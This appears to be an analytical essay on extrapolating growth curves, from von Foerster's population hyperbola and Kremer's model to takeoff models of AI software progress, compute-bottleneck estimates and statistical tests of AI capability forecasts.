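
Von Foerster and his colleagues gave only a loose reason for their equation. Kremer, an economist, later derived almost the same curve from two assumptions. The first is that technology limits population. Let Y be output, A the level of technology and p the population, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × p^α.

Here α is below 1, so output per person falls as more people share the land. The population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. In the simplest version this adjustment is immediate, so income stays at that level and the population can grow only as technology improves:

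growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α).

Kremer's second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g × p,

where g measures how inventive each person is. Together the two assumptions give

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α),

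which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

Kremer's evidence for the second assumption includes a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. Larger regions probably began with more people. By 1500, the regions' levels of technology ranked in the same order as their land areas, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120. The sample is small and the regions' land differed in quality, but the comparison provides evidence about the cause of growth, which a fitted curve cannot.

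The first assumption stopped holding. In Kremer's fuller model, the population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually grows faster than the population and income per person rises. Rising income speeds up population growth when incomes are low but slows it when they are high, partly because raising children takes time, which becomes more valuable as wages rise. Wallstreet-online reports that the average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2.

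Von Foerster's team had calculated that a stable population would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They expected this to need deliberate control, and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and in Kremer's model rising incomes alone can cause such a fall.

No goodness-of-fit test in 1960 could have revealed this, because such a test compares a curve with past data, and Kremer's simple and fuller models both predict accelerating growth until incomes become high. World population growth was still accelerating in 1960, so the population totals contained almost no information about what would happen at higher incomes.

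Kremer regressed population growth on population with 30 more years of data, up to 1990, and got an R² of 0.92. The slope was 0.524 percentage points of annual growth per billion people, which still implies infinite population in about 2026, starting from the 1990 population of 5.3 billion. A formal test found little evidence of a break in 1970 when Kremer weighted the data by the length of each period, although an unweighted test did find one. Evidence from outside the series, such as birth rates in countries that were already rich, would have been a better warning.

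### Did economic output follow a hyperbola?

Economists have fitted similar curves to world output and reached different conclusions. Robin Hanson thinks growth has jumped between a few steady rates, David Roodman models it as a hyperbola with random shocks, and Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support a hyperbola.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, fitted 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. His preferred model has three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. It combines two modes x and y as

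(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. For positive a, a larger value makes the switch between modes more abrupt. The fitted doubling times are 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The curve never becomes infinite, but another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks.

That estimate depends heavily on how Hanson combines the modes. A plain sum of four exponentials has the same number of parameters and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but it gives the next mode a doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. If the current mode lasts for as much growth as an earlier mode did, the plain sum puts the next jump in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode Hanson uses.

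Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to output. It reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. This counts against that particular curve, but the comparison favours Hanson's models because they have eight parameters, compared with three for a hyperbola like von Foerster's.

Roodman published his model in 2020 while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. As in Kremer's account, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger. In its simplest form, with output Y and a positive B, such a model is

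change in Y = c × Y^(1+B) × (time step) + random shock.

Without the shocks, the model is a hyperbola. The shocks can make simulated histories reach infinity on different dates, so the model gives a distribution of dates, with a median, instead of a single date.

Roodman explained the need for shocks in a comment on Garfinkel's post, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. If an analyst simply adds errors to a fixed curve without specifying how they behave, he wrote, every curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline. With a model of the shocks, the analyst can judge which histories are likely. In such a model, a slow period need not end the acceleration. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and says "it's impossible to be sure" whether the present one is different.

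Kremer gives a reason to think the slowdown might be lasting, at least for population. Wars and epidemics caused the earlier shortfalls, but rising incomes caused the recent one. If output growth has slowed for a similarly lasting reason, a model that treats the slowdown as bad luck will date the explosion too early.

Garfinkel's objection is about the data, and Kremer's own figures show why it matters. In those figures, population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, but by only 0.03% a year between AD 1 and 800, when there were more people. If growth were hyperbolic, it would have been faster in the later period. Kremer replies that growth does rise over longer periods, from 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.07% between then and 1600. These averages support a speed-up, but we can't tell from them whether it was continuous or came in a few jumps.

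Using several datasets adds less evidence than it seems to, because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison's widely used economic series relies heavily on McEvedy and Jones's population estimates before 1500. Kremer used those estimates too. Brad De Long then estimated output by combining Kremer's population series with an assumed link between population growth and income. Hanson (2000) used De Long's figures, changing only those before 10,000 BC. A hyperbola in the early output data could therefore come largely from the population data.

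Garfinkel thinks long-run history gives little support for a smooth acceleration that will continue, though it doesn't rule out another jump. Roodman concedes much of this in his comment, saying the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

### What carries over to AI forecasts

The failure of one hyperbola does not show that superexponential forecasts are wrong in general. An exponential fitted in 1900 to the previous 25 years of population growth would have given 3.4 billion people for 1990, about a third too few. According to IBTimes UK, von Foerster's curve was also more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s.

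But the curve held for only about one doubling of the population beyond its data, which covered about four. With Lifland's threshold of ten working years, AI 2027's timelines model had to extend the time horizon by about 16 doublings, more than METR's entire record contains.

Everyone could know in 1960 that the population curve would fail before its final date, because the Earth cannot hold an infinite number of people. That argument doesn't apply to AI time horizons, since an infinite time horizon is possible in principle.

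A defender of an AI hyperbola can also argue that AI repairs the broken link in the feedback loop. Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity, because fewer births meant fewer new researchers, but that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers directly. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* makes a related argument about capital. If machines can replace workers, more capital produces more output, which pays for still more capital. The population curve's failure doesn't refute either argument, but it shows that a feedback loop can run for centuries and then stop when one link changes, so a defender needs evidence that each link in the AI version will hold.

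Anyone checking such a forecast should look at growth rates as well as levels, because a new AI model can still be on or above a superexponential curve after doubling times have stopped shrinking. World population was still above von Foerster's curve in 1990, although its doubling time had already stopped shrinking.

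## Do takeoff models rest on the same kind of choice?

Takeoff models largely rest on the same kind of choice, although it is more about the values of a few parameters than the shape of a curve. In the usual equation for software progress, growth reaches infinity if a parameter called r is above 1, stays exponential if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Researchers have estimated r from little data, and their estimates fall on both sides of 1.

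### One equation, three outcomes

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed stock of computers can do with it, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. The usual equation is

dS/dt = k × R^λ × S^(1−β).

Here k is a constant, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the pace. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe productivity in the whole economy.

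The ratio λ/β is r, the return to research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that when effort and software both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies add staff and equipment. Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Replacing R with a multiple of S gives

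dS/dt ∝ S^λ × S^(1−β) = S^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β) = S^(β(r−1)).

If β is positive, the sign of r − 1 determines what happens:

- If r is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves. Each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.
- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and software grows exponentially.
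- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Software keeps improving, but ever more slowly.

If g is the growth rate when AI takes over, the solution for any r other than 1 is

S = S₀ × [1 − gβ(r − 1)t]^(−1/(β(r−1))).

With r above 1, this becomes infinite at t = 1/(gβ(r − 1)).

For example, suppose β is 1 and software is improving fast enough to double in six months when AI takes over. It then improves by these factors:

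| Time since AI took over | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 2 years | 9.1 | 16 | 57 |
| 3 years | 21 | 64 | 7,400 |
| 4 years | 42 | 256 | Infinite since 3 years 7 months |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 1.5 after one year and by a factor of more than 350 after three years.

A small change in r across the threshold at 1 makes little difference at first. With r at 1.02, software would improve for the first few years almost exactly as it would with r at 0.98, and it would not become infinite for 36 years. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far r is from 1 as well as which side it is on. The date when the curve becomes infinite also depends on β. With r at 1.2, the curve gets there in half the time if β is 2 instead of 1.

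With β at 1 and r at 1.15, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The AI 2027 forecasters chose the same rule for time horizons, so the research equation produces the same hyperbola. Ord's objection applies here too, because this family of equations includes no curve between an exponential and a hyperbola.

### The data behind the estimates of r

The best-documented estimate of r, summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, is for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its play. Epoch converted those gains into equivalent savings in computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. The estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

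Two standard errors either side of 0.83 gives a range for r of 0.53 to 1.13. In the example above, software improvement becomes infinite after about five and a half years if r is 1.13, but reaches only 26-fold in that time if r is 0.53. Forecasters must also judge whether AI research resembles work on a chess program.

Epoch also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate is above 1 in all four fields, but none differs significantly from 1. Each estimate uses a single data point, the average rate of improvement over several years, with the number of people publishing in the field as the measure of effort. One data point cannot determine both λ and β, so the results depend heavily on the prior. For vision and reinforcement learning, the data measure efficiency in training rather than in running a model,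 so an r of 1 is not exactly the threshold for explosive growth.

Epoch AI gives most weight to chess and concludes that the evidence for a singularity from software alone is not strong, though it still considers an r above 1 very plausible for software. Estimates of r for the whole US economy are much lower, about 0.25 to 0.32.

The US data also show why a longer series may not help much. Erdil and colleagues had annual figures for productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014. The logarithms of the two series have a correlation of 0.974, because both mostly rise. For estimating λ and β separately, the 67 annual figures are therefore equivalent to about 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or roughly three, independent ones. Their best fit has a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. They could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect.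 The ratio r is better determined if one assumes that λ is positive. But the date when a curve becomes infinite also depends on β, so even an exact value of r would not determine that date.

Analysts also have to choose what to measure. For chess software, research effort could mean the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base, and if it grows twice as fast, the estimate of r is half as large. It may also be unclear whether S should be the recorded measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential. Analysts then have to choose an estimation method, which Erdil and colleagues call "another crucial degree of freedom".

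Some parameters have no historical data at all. Software cannot improve without limit, so a takeoff model needs a ceiling. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, took its ceiling partly from interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. Reviewers checked the results. The study then ran simulations with randomly drawn parameter values. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors called the estimates of the ceiling "especially speculative" and agreed that their range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

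The ceiling affects the size of an explosion more than its timing. In the example with r at 1.2, software takes 2.7 years to reach a ceiling a thousand times its starting level. It would reach a ceiling a trillion times its starting level less than 11 months later.

### Does research need more chips?

In the equation so far, thinking is the only input to research. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software may not supply much more of it.

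Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, take software to be growing about threefold a year, while AI companies' staff grew 2.3-fold and computing power 3.7-fold. If staff are the only input, the return r is 1.3, the ratio of the logarithms of 3 and 2.3. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r falls to 0.96. AI that replaces staff then increases only the one-third share, so the effective return is about 0.32. The same growth rates can give a return well above 1 or far below it, depending on how the inputs are weighted.

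That calculation assumes a fixed weight for each input. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and software growth explodes if r is above 1. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of computers eventually limits research however many AI researchers it runs. Growth then explodes only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

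The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, they can probably substitute one for the other easily. The baseline regression gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

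The other regression measures computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even though computing power itself got cheaper. This regression estimates σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

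To see how much this matters, suppose that labour and computing power start with equal weight and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the computers stay the same:

| Version | σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.58 | 35-fold |
| Baseline, with computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 7-fold |
| Experiments at the scale of the largest models | 0 | None |

The middle row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves the baseline σ to the other side of 1. On data from 2020 onwards, the baseline σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. A σ just below 1 would still allow large gains. At 0.89, unlimited labour could raise research effort about 325-fold before the shortage of computers stopped the increase.

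We can't tell from the fit which version is right. The version with large experiments has a higher R² (0.98 compared with 0.86), but this is partly a result of how its data were constructed. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI's was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Training compute is therefore on both sides of the regression, and the number of large experiments is constant by assumption. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

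The ratio itself is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. A wrong ratio would change σ only if the ratio varied over time.

Newer models do not necessarily remove this choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks, all of which matter to the result. It separates how much AI research a given amount of computing power can supply from the share of tasks AI can do at all. This is more realistic than assuming AI replaces every researcher at once, but it adds parameters, and the author leaves computing power for experiments to future research.

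### How fast has software improved?

An estimate of r also needs a growth rate for AI software, which nobody observes directly. Analysts usually measure how much AI capabilities have improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from extra training compute, and credit the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates made in this way. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and others cover the whole process of building a model. The last column below divides the logarithm of each rate by that of a threefold yearly rise in research effort:

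| What the estimate covers | Software improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The five estimates differ partly because they measure different things. But the two estimates for the whole process differ from each other by even more than the pretraining estimates do. Training compute since 2024 is uncertain, and any error in estimating it changes how much improvement is attributed to software.

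The method may also credit software with progress that depends on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose the algorithms are always good enough, so that A is at least as large as T. Capability is then T². An analyst who divides it by T concludes that software has improved as fast as training compute. But if training compute stops growing, capability stays at T² however much the algorithms improve. A takeoff model with fixed computing power would be relying on software progress that could not happen under those conditions.

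Pretraining methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this problem. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, researchers might find methods that work better at a fixed size.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

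Cunningham and colleagues use such estimates to ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Instead of assuming that research effort rises in proportion to software, they estimate the links between the two. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

r × a × b > 1.

Here a is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and b is the number of points gained when software becomes e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient. Assuming that software efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, r equals 1. Epoch's data relating index scores to training compute give a b of about 6.5. The condition therefore requires a to be above 1/6.5, meaning each point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic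 would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is only about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

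At 9% per point, research effort rises roughly as S^0.56 rather than in proportion to S, so r would have to be above about 1.8 instead of 1, which corresponds to software improving more than about sevenfold a year. Only the tenfold estimate in the table would reverse the conclusion.

Other reasonable changes to the calculation move the result in both directions. Staff account for only part of research, and the paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has that weight, a fourfold gain for staff raises research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point. Even tenfold yearly progress would then be too slow. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would mean a lower r for the same software progress. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six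 months.

But the 9% is an average over all 16 points, and the latest points probably matter more. If the first eight raised productivity by only 20% and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 15% per point, almost exactly the threshold. Choosing a starting date for METR's trend raises the same difficulty. The calculation also leaves out economic feedback, in which better AI brings in money for more chips. Including it would make acceleration more likely.

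"Not yet" is therefore a sensible reading of the evidence, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What a causal equation adds

The modellers' best reply is that their equations, unlike a line through past horizons, describe causes. In these models, growth speeds up because better software can do more research, and slows because improvements get harder to find or because experiments need chips. A modeller can therefore work out what should happen if the supply of chips stops growing or if AI replaces the research staff, which a trend fit cannot show.

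Researchers can also study the links separately. Cunningham and colleagues argue that testing for acceleration now requires knowing only the present strength of each link, not the whole relationship between intelligence and research output. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as many chips.

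They also cite a METR experiment that tested one link directly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress had almost stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human work on the same problem cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The experiment covers only one task, but it provides evidence about how AI-run research progresses, which no fit to past totals could provide.

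Such evidence narrows the choice of curve because the curvature has to match defensible values of λ and β. But the modeller still has to assume that those values stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training needs two algorithms and AI improves only one. If each uses half the computing power, even perfecting one can only double overall efficiency. Progress could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stall when the other algorithm became the limit.

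Nearly all the historical data also come from a period when people did the research and computing power was growing quickly. Takeoff models apply the equation to a situation where AI does the research, often with computing power held fixed. Ho and Whitfill warn that using it so far outside the observed conditions is likely to mislead, and call for experiments. Until more experiments are done, a modeller can defend an r of either 0.8 or 1.2 from the published estimates, and has just as much freedom in choosing σ.

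## Can better statistics tell us which curve to use?

Better statistics can only partly tell us which curve to use. Tests on later data can identify curves that predict badly, and records of past forecasts show how large the errors usually are. But the AI data cover too few years to choose between curves whose predictions differ only several years ahead.

### Testing a curve on later data

A close fit to past data can result from overfitting. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found a clear example when they compared six equations for the falling costs of 62 technologies. One equation, from the economist William Nordhaus, makes cost depend on both the date and total production so far. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts had such large and erratic errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

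Analysts can compare curves by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from an earlier date and checking them against what happened next. A common version is expanding-window cross-validation. The analyst fits each curve to the AI models released by, say, January 2024, and records how far its predictions are from the results of later models. The analyst then adds one more model to the fit and repeats the test until the data run out, and chooses the curve with the smallest average error.

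This is closer to real forecasting than the test in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which left out one observation at a time and used later data to predict earlier results. (The held-out tests by Barry and by Nguyen and Fithian left out tasks, not dates, so they compared success curves rather than trends.)

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough test of this kind on AI trends is *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. These are the eight curves, in Epoch's order from slowest to fastest growth:

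| Curve | Equation |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with one bend or none | A standard score (BIC) decides whether to add the bend |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

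For METR's data, y is already a logarithm, so the curve labelled "exponential" is a double exponential in the horizon itself.

Epoch prepared the data in four ways. It used only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score so far on each day, or a daily series that rises steadily from one record to the next. The last version keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch scored the curves at five distances, from the next release to a year ahead, and chose six months as its main test before comparing them. It scored the first two versions of the data in two ways each, which gave six rankings for each of four measures, or 24 in all. Choosing the distance in advance was a useful precaution, because all five distances would have given 120 rankings to pick from.

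Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and the reasoning split predicted best across those three. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A later Epoch AI analysis of the Capabilities Index put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's rules may explain this, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not targeted. But WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

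The winning curve is still a pair of straight lines, which on METR's chart means exponential growth at a new, faster pace rather than doubling times that keep shrinking. However, several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. To see which curves were close to the best, Epoch dropped one AI model at a time (or a tenth of the daily data) and checked whether the winner changed. It counted a curve as one of the best if it won at least 5% of these trials, so with 20 models or fewer, a curve needed to win only one.

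The choice of candidates also limits what the study could find. Epoch constrained the smooth curves to bend upwards, and none has a ceiling. Only the bent line or the split could show a slowdown, so the study tests steady growth against acceleration and provides little evidence about a plateau.

The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI's tests on METR's data start in January 2024, when nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models because the first ones came out that September. It is also uncertain whether reasoning models explain the change in trend, since some earlier fits, including Epoch's fit to its index, date the change to months before those models came out. Epoch acknowledges that "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived together, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power when a model answers.

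Agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people design benchmarks partly in response to the models that exist at the time. If so, the 2024 speed-up on both Epoch's index and METR's chart could come from a shared flaw in measurement. Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models.

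### Why a six-month test cannot settle a three-year forecast

The earlier example of 12 models over two years shows the difficulty. Suppose the true trend bends upwards with a curvature c of 0.3, and the models scatter around it by half a doubling. A straight line misses the bend, and a quadratic has to estimate it from noisy data. At a time t from the midpoint, the average squared errors from these two sources are

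- straight line: c² × (t² − q)²
- quadratic: s² × (t² − q)²

Here q is the average of t² in the data and s is the standard error of the estimated curvature. The factor (t² − q)² and the other sources of error are the same for both curves, so the quadratic predicts better on average only if c is larger than s. In this example s is 0.41, which is larger than c, so the straight line should predict better in the test even though the trend is accelerating.

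Even when cross-validation picks the line, the line's forecasts are too low. Six months after the last release, the error is a little over half a doubling, which is less than METR's usual uncertainty about a single model. After three years, it is 4.7 doublings, a factor of about 26. The quadratic would typically do even worse at that distance, because its estimate of the bend is so uncertain. Cross-validation can identify the curve that predicts better with the available data, but that curve may have the wrong shape.

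Testing forecasts at three years would be more informative, but there is almost no data to test them against. A forecast made from METR's data up to January 2024, Epoch's earliest cutoff, can't be tested at three years until January 2027.

### Backtests on AI benchmarks

An earlier paper, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), tested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. The methods predicted scores on six benchmarks from either a model's training compute or its release date. Some predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a benchmark score with a logistic curve. That measure was either an Elo rating, based on people's choices between two models' answers, or a combined score from other benchmarks.

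The study divided the models into four groups by date and predicted each of the last three groups from everything before it. These are the typical errors for the best models, on a scale where a perfect score is 1:

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the combined score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

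Forecasting from release date and a measure of general ability worked best, with errors of eight to ten percentage points. But few models were at the frontier, and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

They then used the Elo method to forecast three benchmarks for AI agents, a different kind of test from those in the backtest. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted that by January 2026 models would score 54% in a simple software setup and 87% in the best setups. The forecast reaches 90% in January 2028 for the simple setup and in March 2026 for the best ones. The choice of how much help to give the models therefore moved the date by 22 months, and forecasters can't use a backtest of curves to make that choice.

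The two published points of the forecast for the best setups imply a score of roughly 73% to 79% for July 2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, so the forecast did better than AI 2027's. This is a good result for a simple curve, but it tests the forecast only about five months after publication. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for matching the expert baseline still ran from August 2025 to May 2033, even with the ceiling fixed at 1.67.

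Even estimates of the present can be unstable. In February 2026, a forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to estimate the METR horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex before METR had published them. The forecaster scored models on ten other benchmarks and related those scores to the horizons of eight models METR had already measured. Opus 4.6 came out far ahead, largely because of one strong result on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding that one model changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks, which moved GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6.

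The forecaster's judgement was more stable than the statistical model. The forecaster had distrusted the first result and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's figure was about 12 hours, less than half a doubling higher.

### Showing the choices instead of making them

If the data cannot settle a choice, an analyst can at least show how much it matters. Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016, and Simonsohn and colleagues proposed the closely related specification curve in 2020. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes both as listing the defensible ways to do an analysis and running them all. A specification curve also sorts the results by size and shows which choices produced each one. The number of combinations can grow quickly, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) has 960 for one social science study.

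A small version for METR's trend has 24. Suppose the question is when AI will be able to do long software projects, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. The analyst can start the data in 2019, 2023 or 2024, keep the doubling time constant or shorten each doubling by 10%, require 50% or 80% success (taking the 80% horizon to be five times shorter), and set the threshold at a working month or a working year. The dates run from November 2026 to September 2031, with a median of March 2028. Averaged over all the other combinations, each choice moves the date by this much:

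| Choice | Change in the date |
|---|---|
| Data from 2019 instead of 2024 | 24 months later |
| Working year instead of working month | 12 months later |
| Constant doubling time instead of 10% shorter each time | 11 months later |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 8 months later |

The table shows where more evidence would help most, but the 24 dates are not a probability distribution. Adding a third curve, on which each doubling takes 20% less time, moves the median to November 2027 without adding any evidence about AI. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes more generally that no multiverse is "correct", and that too many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect.

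No AI forecast seems to have included a full analysis of this kind. Epoch's comparison comes closest, but it ranks the curves without giving the arrival dates they imply. In a related field, *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how far academic evaluations trail the best AI models, describes its checks as "not a completed specification curve" because it did not test every combination of its choices.

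Forecasters do combine several curves by weighting them. Lifland set his weights by judgement, while Korenblit used the ones that best predicted left-out observations. Korenblit's method is less subjective, but its weights still reflect how well the curves predict within the period of the data. How forecasters report the combination also matters. For Moss's linear and quadratic trends, the full range of dates is more informative than an equally weighted average. That average puts a 125-year horizon in spring 2031, which is outside the linear trend's 95% interval and more than a year after the quadratic's mean date.

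Analysts can also fix their choices before seeing the results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) combines this with a multiverse analysis. For each of 324 finance papers, AI agents set the full list of alternative analyses before any agent runs one, and the agents may not read other people's critiques of the paper. Among AI forecasters, Epoch fixed its six-month test in advance, and Pimpale and colleagues published their code with dated predictions. But no forecaster seems to have committed in advance to the curves, the fitting window, the threshold and the rule for adding new models. Doing so would take little work, and it would have prevented the April 2026 change to Kokotajlo's required horizon. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for open data where feasible and independent replication before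 governments rely on such trends.

### Error bars from other technologies

A dozen AI models are too few to show much about how often trends change. Other technologies have longer records, and researchers have used those records to measure how wrong simple extrapolations usually are.

Nagy and colleagues used cost data covering 10 to 39 years for each technology. Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total amount produced, gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, generalized to mean that cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between equations. An equation with one more parameter did worse when forecasting far ahead, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to overfitting. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that Wright's and Moore's laws usually err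 in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

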